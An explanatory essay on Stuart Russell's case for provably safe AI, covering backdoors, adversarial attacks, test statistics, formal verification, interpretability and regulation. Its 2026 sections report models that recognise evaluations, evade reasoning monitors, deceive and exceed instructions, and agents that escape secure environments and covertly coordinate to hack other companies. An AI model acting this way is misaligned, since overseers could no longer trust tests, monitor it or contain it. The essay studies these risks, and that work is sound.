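# Stuart Russell's case for provably safe AI over black-box models

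## Why does Russell say black-box models cannot be guaranteed safe?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that developers should build AI systems whose safety they can prove mathematically. He thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are too opaque for such a proof. Russell directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. For more than a decade, he has worked mainly on how people can keep power over machines that may come to outperform them, which he calls the problem of control.

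Russell made the case on 25 July 2023 to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed deep learning. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Russell said that AI researchers had for decades built systems they understood, but that the newer systems' "internal principles of operation remain a mystery". He said that safe AI must be as predictable by analysis as an aeroplane's autopilot. Neither of the other witnesses offered a guarantee of safety. Bengio said that current methods were not demonstrably safe, and Amodei, whose company had launched a new model that month, described its safety measures as far from perfect.

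### Training, testing and proving

A language model is a program that gives the probability of each possible next word after a stretch of text. The simplest kind counts how often one word follows another. In *Written Testimony*, the longer text he submitted for the hearing, Russell described ChatGPT as the same idea, except that it picks each word based on roughly the previous 3,000 and uses a circuit with 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train such a circuit, developers start with arbitrary parameter values and run several hundred billion words of text through it. At each step, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the word that actually came next more likely. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about chemistry into the circuit.

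Two shorter rounds of training follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from conversations between two paid people, one asking questions and the other answering as a helpful machine would. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, and the developers train the model to give answers like those that ranked well.

The resulting model is a black box in the sense that nobody can explain what its numbers do in the way an engineer could explain a gearbox. This is true even though anyone who has the file can read all 175 billion of them.

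A proof about a program usually starts from an account of how the program works. For example, the formal specification of a sorting program, an exact mathematical statement of what it must do, might require that every output list contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, in ascending order. A tester can check the results for ten thousand lists, while formal verification proves that the program meets the specification for every possible list. The prover reasons from the program's instructions. Each pass moves the smallest remaining item to the front of the unsorted items, so after *k* passes the first *k* items are in order, and after the last pass the whole list is.

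An attempt to prove an AI system safe can fail because nobody has an exact statement of what they want. For example, there is no formula for "gives no help to a bomb-maker". It can also fail because nobody can show, from how the program works, that it meets such a statement. Russell's criticism of language models is mainly about this second problem.

### The argument

Russell says that for most of its history, AI resembled aeronautics. Researchers broke intelligence into parts, analysed each part mathematically, and assembled the parts into systems. They could usually predict whether a design change would improve performance. They gave up this approach with end-to-end training, in which a single optimisation process shapes the whole circuit from raw input to final output. Russell does not object to learning itself. He describes AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as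 a traditional game-playing system that explores a tree of possible moves and uses neural networks to choose branches and score positions, so an engineer can at least say what role each network has.

Russell also classed the training as imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce people's choices of words. People choose words for reasons, such as wanting to persuade someone, sell something or get married. A system that becomes good at reproducing those choices may acquire something that works like the aims behind them, much as a model trained on mixed languages learns to stick to one at a time. His example was "Sydney", a pre-release version of GPT-4 inside Microsoft's Bing search engine, which urged the journalist Kevin Roose at length to leave his wife. Russell's point is that no one could look inside Sydney to check whether it had a goal or was only continuing a love scene,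 though the same opacity leaves his own hypothesis about goals unconfirmed.

Developers try to correct a model's behavior afterwards with human feedback. Russell granted that this makes racist remarks, improper medical advice and help with bioweapons rarer, but it does not eliminate them. Ranking answers changes how often bad outputs appear on the kinds of questions that people ranked. It does not help anyone understand how the model works, so it brings a proof of safety no closer. Later in the testimony, reprinted in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he called such methods "highly porous" and likened them to a reactor that leaks all the time and often explodes.

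"Porous" is a judgement on how well the corrections worked in 2023. Russell (2024) made a stronger claim in *AI*, a talk to a meeting of safety researchers, where he said that companies had chosen "a technology direction about which it's impossible to make high confidence statements". He illustrated it with a mock history of aviation in which the industry breeds ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes, then lobbies against the regulator who wants evidence that the birds will not eat the passengers.

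A record of failures is enough to show that the corrections sometimes fail. But showing that the technology cannot provide high confidence in its safety requires explaining why testing, direct proof and inspecting a model's internals must all fall short, and in the talk Russell mostly assumes that they do.

### The studies he cited

The testimony rests on three pieces of research. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make image classifiers that scored well change their label. They found changes too faint for a person to see. They could also choose the wrong label, and got one network to label a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to a single training run.

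In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a contractor hired to train a company's network can plant a backdoor that testing will not find. The contractor adds a hidden check for a digital signature. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when a slightly altered input carries a valid signature, it gives whatever output the contractor likes. To find such an input without the contractor's secret key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which those assumptions rule out. Someone who read the network's parameters might still notice the added check, but for a narrower family of models, the same researchers gave a construction that hides the backdoor from that reader too.

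The Go result came from researchers close to Russell. In *Adversarial policies beat superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. It won more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo outplays any human, yet it was otherwise poor at Go and lost to amateurs. It induced KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect until too late. One of the researchers learned the trick and won with it unaided. Russell told the senators that an average player could do this, but the researcher was a strong amateur. In 2024, members of the group tried three kinds of defence, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

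This work shows that a network can perform very well on the inputs it normally receives and still fail on inputs that someone has deliberately searched for. None of it is about language models or shows that ordinary training produces dangerous aims.

### What a clean run of tests is worth

In the best case, testers draw *n* requests independently from the same mix the system will meet in use, and see no failures. If the system fails on a fraction *p* of requests in that mix, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

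Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about three hundred tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. A service that answers a billion requests a day could meet the stricter standard and still fail nearly a thousand times a day.

The rule helps interpret companies' published results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. This is a large improvement, but it only guarantees a failure rate below about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent runs. If the test had a thousand such runs, the true rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%.

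Even this modest bound assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. An adversary violates that assumption by searching for the one input in a billion that causes a failure, as the Go researchers did. The signature backdoor is the extreme case, because no feasible number of tests would reveal it. The bound also fails if a model can distinguish tests from real use. The tests then measure only how it behaves under test, so three million clean runs, or even three billion, would not bound its failure rate in real use.

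### Proofs about the network itself

Sampling is sometimes avoidable, because a trained network is a mathematical function and one can prove things about it directly from its parameters. Researchers most often prove local robustness, which means that every picture differing from a given picture *x* by at most a small number ε in each pixel receives the same label. Such a proof covers an enormous number of pictures and doesn't require understanding how the network recognises anything. Russell's 2024 claim is therefore too strong if read literally, since people do make high-confidence statements about black-box models, though these are narrow statements about small models.

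Verification methods are limited by the amount of computation they need. In a common type of network, each artificial neuron either outputs zero or passes its input along unchanged. Once we specify which neurons are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no one knows a method that avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. They also found a way to skip most of the patterns in practice, and verified properties of 300-neuron networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that when an intruding aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays under a fixed threshold. This property could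 be stated exactly because the networks have only five inputs, all physical quantities such as speeds and angles.

Newer tools compute a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. This is fast, but the ranges ignore how neurons vary together, so they widen with depth and may be too loose to prove anything. The tools then split the problem into cases and try again. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such software, held its sixth round in 2025. Its benchmarks over the years have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the property to be proved is still robustness to small changes in particular images. The ChatGPT model that Russell described is more than a thousand times larger, and a proof about one prompt and its close variants would not cover other prompts.

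Understanding a network does reduce the computation needed to prove things about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied tiny language-model-style networks trained only to pick the largest of a few numbers. They used 102 different strategies to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy, and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more knowledge of the mechanism. They also found that small unexplained errors in each part of a network add up until the bound is useless, a problem that matters for larger networks too. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose having AI turn what a trained network has learned into ordinary code, then verifying the code instead of the network.

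### Reading the insides

Mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, could in principle supply the account that Russell finds missing. In 2023 he mentioned it only in a footnote, comparing it to neuroscience with better instruments. A complete account has proved difficult, and two of the largest teams in the field have since scaled back their ambitions. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that Google DeepMind's group had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

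The more modest tools have nonetheless weakened Russell's claim to the Senate that there was no way to find out what objectives a language model has formed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial way to do this. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in a sentence or two, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from those sentences alone, so the sentences have to carry real information. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the sentences indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so in its output. Other methods corroborated the finding. But the training does not directly reward faithful explanations, so a plausible sentence may be wrong. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses tools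 of this family in its production monitors, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Some researchers think the pessimism has gone too far. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that individual neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely, although the field had long treated them as hopeless mixtures of unrelated meanings. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are now understandable in models of up to trillions of parameters, and that much of the apparent mixing in an early image network came from flaws in its architecture.

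If that holds up, "mystery" will no longer be the right word, but a guarantee would still be some way off. A description that usually predicts when a neuron fires is a statistical finding, while a proof must also cover the remaining cases and everything that billions of such parts do in combination. The same methods have also produced support for Russell's view of after-the-fact correction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous material, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

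### What tests of new models found in 2026

OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model, but its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that OpenAI dropped the model's October release after it scored poorly on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay and added Jain's remark that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks.

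A defender of testing can fairly count this as a success, because the tests were hard enough for a model to fail and OpenAI acted on the results. It also fits Russell's account of what engineers lost with end-to-end training, since a new version of a well-behaved model behaved worse, and it took tests on the trained model to establish that. Neither report gives a cause, but excessive persistence looks more like a result of rewarding a system for finishing tasks than of imitation. That is closer to Russell's older worry about machines that pursue a badly specified objective.

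GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But its scores are harder to interpret than GPT-6 Astra's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the safety report that accompanied the release as finding more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The 3/*n* rule assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and these findings make that assumption doubtful for a commercial product. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves as well when nobody is testing it, though the findings don't prove that it behaves worse.

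### The remarks that have dated

Russell also told the Senate what language models could not do, and this part of his testimony is now outdated. In the text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published, he wrote that they could not deliberate at length because each input passes through a fixed number of circuit layers. He also wrote that they had difficulty devising complex plans and still could not add long numbers correctly after millions of examples. He did not see even the beginning of an idea of how they might match a great scientific achievement such as the detection of gravitational waves.

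Models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each word they write adds another pass through the layers. Long addition does not hold back a system like GPT-6 Astra, which, OpenAI reports, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

Very little of the argument depends on these remarks. The parameters of a strong model are as hard to reason from as those of a weak one, and 3/*n* is the same for both. The exception is Russell's conclusion from Go that superhuman performance may be partly an illusion because the systems fail to generalise. This still holds as a warning about hostile inputs, though it now looks doubtful as a judgement of the systems' ability.

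Greater ability has also made the models harder to check. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

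## What does Russell want built and required instead?

Russell told the senators that researchers will eventually develop AI that is provably safe and beneficial, and that governments can then require it. In his testimony, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he named four lines of research that could lead to such AI: machines that learn human preferences, formal oracles, well-founded AI, and formal methods from computer science. Each would guarantee something different. For the years before they are ready, he proposed rules that put the burden of proof on developers.

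### Learning what people want

Russell traces much of the danger of AI to the practice of giving machines fixed objectives. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. His alternative is the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine serves human preferences that it is uncertain about. He explained it in a lecture at Oxford in February 2025, which Cheng describes in *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*. The human and the machine have the same payoff, but the machine has to learn what that payoff is from what the human does. Such a machine asks permission before doing anything the human might dislike, and it lets the human switch it off.

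Suppose a machine is considering an action that it thinks is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the machine announces the action and gives the user time to switch it off, the user stops it only when the action is bad, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. For any action of uncertain value *U*, waiting gives the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the average of *U* and never less than 0.

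This assumes the user judges the action correctly. If the user makes the wrong call with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, and once *e* is above one third the machine does better by not asking. It also assumes the machine stays uncertain. A machine that is sure *U* is positive gains nothing by waiting, even if it is mistaken.

In his 2024 talk to safety researchers, Russell said that they still had to understand how real people depart from rationality, and how to stop a machine from satisfying people's preferences by changing them. He hoped that many machines playing the game at once would not get in each other's way, but nobody had yet formulated that as a theorem, let alone proved it. The best demonstration he could point to was an assistant in the video game Minecraft that works out what a player is building and helps. In a footnote to the testimony, he concedes that the technology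 is far from ready to serve as a template that regulators could require.

The same footnote describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of an assistance game. Russell calls that method porous, so learning from human judgements cannot be enough for a guarantee. The guarantee has to come from the machine's uncertainty and an accurate model of how people's behaviour reveals what they want.

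### Formal oracles

A formal oracle is an AI that may only choose the next valid step in a sound reasoning system. From "every prime above 2 is odd" and "*p* is a prime above 2", it may derive "*p* is odd", but no rule lets it derive "*p* is 7". It needs skill to pick the few useful steps out of a vast number of valid ones. A black-box model can make these choices, because a bad choice wastes time but cannot produce a false conclusion.

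Every answer is guaranteed to follow from the premises if the rules are sound and the program enforcing them is correct, but the answers are true only if the premises are. Russell thought such systems would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still have enormous economic value. He said oracles might be a third option if the world ever had to choose between shutting AI down and driving off a cliff.

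He also said that an oracle cannot lie to people or manipulate them. The design rules out lying, but manipulation is harder to exclude because a system that chooses which truths to report has some influence over its readers, though not much if they ask a precise question and get only the answer and its proof. An oracle with enough chemistry among its premises would also give correct answers to someone planning a poisoning.

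This direction has probably advanced the most since 2023. Language models now write proofs in languages such as Lean, whose proof checker rejects any invalid step, so a mathematician can rely on the theorem without trusting the model. But few subjects outside mathematics and software have premises exact enough for such proofs.

### Well-founded AI

Well-founded AI is Russell's name for systems built from understood parts, so that properties of the whole can be derived from the parts. One material for such systems is the probabilistic program, which describes how a situation might have come about, including the element of chance. Russell (2023), in *Safe AI*, a set of slides, gives an example about people who open many fake accounts. Its first lines amount to this:

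```
number of people = about 1,000, give or take a factor of ten
H                = a random fraction, on average 20/21
honest(x)        = true with probability H
logins(x)        = 1 if honest(x); otherwise about 100,
                   give or take a factor of ten
```

The program has no rule about people with two logins, but it implies that they are dishonest, whatever the value of *H*, because an honest person has zero chance of having two. It also implies that most logins are fake even though about 95% of people are honest. Among 2,100 people, one would expect about 2,000 honest ones with 2,000 logins between them. The other 100 would have about 10,000 logins if each had a hundred.

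Other lines of the program make logins with the same dishonest owner much more likely to trade with and recommend one another. Given a record of trades and recommendations, the program can infer the probable owners.

These conclusions are certain only if the model's assumptions are true. The model would classify an honest person who opens a second login for work as dishonest with probability 1. But an engineer can find the line that causes this error, change it to allow honest people two logins, and derive the consequences again, which nobody can yet do with a language model.

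The hard part is building whole agents this way, on top of verified software, as Russell wants. He admits at the end of his slides that much work remains. An agent that has to recognise faces or understand speech will probably need a trained network, and the derivation then needs an exact statement of what that network does.

### Code that carries its own proof

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that includes formal verification and ways of generating programs that are correct by construction. Its guarantees assume that the hardware executes instructions as its designers describe. Russell told the Senate that the field was well established but barely overlapped with AI research, and that the overlap would have to grow considerably before anyone could formally guarantee safety.

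His own plans lean on one of the field's inventions. Proof-carrying code, which the testimony credits to a 1997 paper by the computer scientist George Necula, lets a computer run a stranger's program without trusting the stranger. It works as follows:

1. The receiver publishes a policy, such as "read only inside the array", and the rules of logic that a proof may use.
2. The producer writes a program, works out which statements must be true for it to obey the policy, and proves them.
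3. The producer sends the program and the proof together.
4. The receiver works out the same statements from the program that arrived, and a proof checker confirms every step. If any step fails, the receiver refuses to run the program.

The producer has to find the proof, which can take great ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical. If someone tampers with the program in transit, the statements to be proved change and the old proof will normally no longer fit. If it does still fit, the altered program also obeys the policy.

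Take a program that adds up an array *a* of *n* items, stored at positions 0 to *n* − 1:

```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The policy requires that whenever the program reads `a[i]`, *i* is at least 0 and less than *n*. The producer supplies an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is *i* ≥ 0. It is true at the start because *i* is 0, and each pass keeps it true because it adds 1 to *i*. The program reads `a[i]` only after passing the test *i* < *n*. Together, the invariant and the test give 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, as the policy requires. This proof covers arrays of every length, including empty ones.

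Suppose the programmer types `i <= n` by mistake. The producer would have to prove that any *i* from 0 through *n* is less than *n*, which is false when *i* = *n*. With four items, the program would read positions 0 to 3 correctly and then read position 4, which is outside the array. A tester might miss this, because the next cell of memory often holds something harmless, such as a zero. The receiver would reject the program without running it, since no valid proof exists.

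The proof does not show that the program adds anything up. A version that subtracts each item would pass, and so would one that leaves out the last line and reads `a[0]` forever. The proof also does not cover what anybody does with the total.

The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds large arrays of numbers. A proof that the program reads only within the bounds of those arrays holds whatever the numbers are, so it would hold equally for a harmless model and for one that helps bomb-makers. To learn anything about the model's behavior from a proof, the receiver needs a policy that covers behavior, and somebody has to write that policy precisely enough that compliance can be proved.

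### Machines that run nothing unproved

Research on safer designs does not stop people from using unsafe ones. Anyone can copy software at no cost and publish it anonymously, so Russell considers it essentially impossible to police. But only a few manufacturers can make high-end chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He would therefore build a check into the hardware so that computers run only software with evidence of safety, rather than anything they don't recognise as malicious, as they do now.

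At first the evidence could be a digital signature from an authorised producer, like those that web browsers already check. Later, every program would carry its own proof. Russell prefers proofs because the chip can check them without a licensing authority that might abuse its power. To speed up the change, software companies could release new versions that run only on checking machines, so anyone who wanted current software would have to buy one. Criminals would need these machines too, and ordinary malware would not run on them.

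Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech*, a summary of Russell's January 2026 webinar, reports that the hardware and security specialists he consulted were reasonably optimistic. But the scheme still needs an authority to decide which policy the chips enforce, and it doesn't cover the powerful chips already in use. Until someone can prove more about an AI system than where it reads in memory, the hardware would also have to enforce a weak policy or reject every large model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro later built a wider programme around hardware of this kind.

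### Red lines and the burden of proof

Russell does not want regulation to wait for any of this. In December 2023, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, his second submission to the Senate, Russell (2023) reduced the rules he wants to the principle that developers should demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. Governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way. In July, he had said that sandwiches face far more regulations than AI does.

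"Safe" is too vague a property to prove, because a general-purpose system can do harm in countless ways and cultures disagree about some of them. Russell therefore starts with red lines, clearly unacceptable behaviours that a developer must show its system will not exhibit. His first examples included a system copying itself and breaking into other computers. A system that crossed a red line would have to leave the market at once, and every copy of an open-source system would have to register itself and contain code that let the regulator shut it down. He added that a system could respect every red line and still do harm.

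The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which Russell wrote with eight colleagues, gives three criteria for a good red line: the behaviour should be well defined, obviously unacceptable, and unacceptable everywhere. Two of his earlier choices, defamation (listed in 2023) and advice on biological weapons (listed in 2024), do poorly by that standard. The article concedes that defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries, and that whether weapons advice is effective depends on what the user already knows.

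Rules against self-replication and break-ins are better candidates for proof, though whether an action counts as a break-in depends on whether the computer's owner gave permission, which no program can establish from its own code. A developer could instead prove something stricter, such as that the system can connect only to a short list of addresses. A small conventional program between the model and the network could enforce that limit, and developers could verify that program without understanding the model. However, an agent restricted in this way could do much less.

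Russell says companies usually object that no current model could comply with a rule requiring high confidence, and that China would win if America imposed one. He replied in 2024 that this was not the human race's problem, because the companies had chosen the technology. Stellar Moments quotes him as saying in the webinar that the same excuse "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations" or for medicines, buildings or aeroplanes.

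That is a good answer to who should bear the burden, but it does not supply an alternative, and Russell himself says the alternatives are not ready. Applied strictly today, the rule would keep most large models off the market. Russell accepts this. He told the Senate that if a provider cannot show that a system meets the criteria, "so be it". He also expects the rule to push companies into research they have neglected and doesn't expect them to start on their own. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him as believing that every head of a leading AI company wants to disarm, but that competitors would overtake any who did so alone, and investors would remove them.

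### A proof or a number

The comparison with aviation supports a looser standard than proof. Regulators certify an airliner based on calculations, component tests and flight trials, without a mathematical proof that it will not crash. Russell's own demands have moved between the two standards.

In December 2023 he asked for proofs that systems would not cross the red lines. In 2024 he told researchers that AI needed formal mathematical guarantees, and that a system built properly would need no testing. At Oxford in 2025 he called for "some kind of mathematical safety guarantee", in Cheng's words. A month later, the World Economic Forum article described formal proof as the gold standard but allowed other approaches, including a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a particular use.

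By 2026 Russell was putting numbers on acceptable risk. In an interview that January, he said that companies must prove their systems safe and beneficial, and that the acceptable risk of human extinction was presumably zero. In the webinar the same month, according to Stellar Moments, he suggested that a system might be allowed to impersonate a human once a month, but that the limit for extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million a year. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) reports that he repeated that figure for loss of control in a Guardian article in September. He wrote that some company heads put the risk at one in ten or one in five.

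A threshold suits a regulator better than a demand for certainty, because different harms justify different amounts of caution. But it does not make compliance easier. Under the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 300 million independent years of operation without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that a yearly risk is below one in 100 million. The developer would instead have to calculate the risk from an understanding of the system, as engineers do for a reactor, and developers lack that understanding of black-box models. Even with a proof, they would still have to estimate the chance that one of its assumptions is false.

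Russell has also promoted liability, a remedy that requires neither a proof nor a threshold. Companies liable for the harm their systems do would need insurance, and insurers would insist on safety measures. He cites the American insurers who jointly created Underwriters Laboratories to certify electrical goods after early wiring caused fires and electrocutions. This might work for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could pay claims after human extinction.

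### What governments ask for

Governments in late 2026 mostly ask for less than Russell does. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce serious risks. In the United States, the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models that summer but did not publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Such evaluations can find dangerous behaviour, but a clean result does not rule out dangerous behaviour that the tests missed.

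Tests also protect people only if failing them has consequences. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports that Russell, speaking in Paris that February, asked his audience to imagine that the world had set up tests for advanced AI and that the systems had started failing all of them.

Russell's September article was a reply to Dario Amodei, who had testified beside him in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on safety could keep up, and compared this to the safety car that slows a Formula One race without stopping it. Russell rejected the comparison, writing that an aircraft enters service when it has passed its tests, even if that takes more than a year. But he noticed that Amodei also wanted models above a certain level of capability to hold certificates of safety, which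 is close to Russell's own position. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

By then AI agents had crossed one of Russell's original red lines. Hiscott and colleagues report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. In July 2026, after cooperating covertly, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

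These cases support his choice of red line but also show a gap in the rule. Russell usually asks for the demonstration before release, but these agents were running inside the companies that made them, so a certificate due at release would have come too late. To prevent such a break-in, the requirement would have to apply before a developer first runs a capable agent on a machine with any route to the internet. Russell's hardware would in principle do this, because it would check every program before running it, including in the developer's own data centre.

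## What did Tegmark and Omohundro propose, and is proof the only path?

Russell wants computer chips to check every program before running it. In September 2023, six weeks after Russell's first Senate testimony, *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed similar checks for anything an AI could use to cause a catastrophe, from drones to nuclear weapons. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro is an AI researcher in Palo Alto.

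Tegmark and Omohundro credit Russell with a strong case for proof-carrying code, but rely on it more heavily than he does. Russell's assistance games are safe only if the machine has the right aim. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that some machines will be hostile or work for hostile people, and look for limits that hold whatever the machine's aims. They also call their approach the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

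### Rules built into hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro define a provably compliant system as any hardware, software or social institution that provably meets a formal specification. Their examples of provably compliant hardware include a lock that opens only for a correct key, an aeroplane that will not fly into buildings, and a graphics chip that runs only proof-carrying code.

A provable contract is secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. The name comes from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out a transaction once its conditions are met. A provable meta-contract controls how people create or change other contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure. At the highest level, a meta-contract might encode basic human values that every other contract has to satisfy.

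Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them. They want hardware to enforce the rules because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who enforce them now. The meta-contracts for changing those rules bring back some of that risk. If a change takes four votes out of five, a hostile AI has to win over four officials instead of one, and we can't prove how hard that would be.

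Some of the contracts would work even on black-box models. For example, a chip could need a steady supply of digital tokens to run, so that a regulator could slow or shut down an AI system by withholding them. The designers would have to prove things about the chip and the tokens, but they wouldn't need to know anything about the model.

### Learning with a network, running something else

For AI itself, the paper sets out a route in three steps:

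1. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge, often by training a neural network.
2. AI rewrites what it has discovered as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. People write the specification, with help from AI.
3. Computers and operating systems everywhere run only code that carries such a proof.

The final product would generally not be a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this need not make it slower or less capable, because networks are special in how they learn. A small change to one parameter changes a network's error slightly, so an algorithm can calculate which way to adjust every parameter. Ordinary code can't be improved this way, because changing one character usually breaks the program. After training, however, the network is a fixed calculation, and other parallel programs could be as efficient. Tegmark and Omohundro add that conventional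 methods already beat networks at some basic tasks, such as estimating a function of a few variables between known points.

This argument is weaker than it seems. A network is already a program, made up of its parameters and the code that multiplies them. But a verifier needs a program with a structure that a proof can use, like the invariant *i* ≥ 0 in the array example. It isn't clear that such a program exists for recognising a dog, and success with functions of a few variables is weak evidence that it does.

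The first step also requires running a network that nobody has proved anything about. The paper's rule covers only AI that people deploy. Russell's rule about release has the same gap, and it would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If every powerful chip ran only proved code, developers could not train a new network unless they could prove that nothing it did during training would affect anything outside the training environment.

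### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A proof checker goes through the steps one at a time, so its work grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a minimal language for proofs.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If a prover had two choices at each of 100 steps, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ candidate proofs, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to search by brute force. Checking any one of them would take only 100 steps.

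A prover can greatly shorten its search by guessing a statement that lies halfway through the proof. It can then look for two proofs of length *n* instead of one of length 2*n*, which means searching 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates instead of 2²ⁿ. When *n* is 50, the number falls from about 10³⁰ to about 2 × 10¹⁵. The saving depends on choosing a halfway statement that is true and useful, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at this.

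They were right about that. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

As with a formal oracle, nobody has to trust the AI that chooses the proof steps. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that if a model makes up nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. But an AI that could alter the checker could make it accept anything, so Tegmark and Omohundro let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker.

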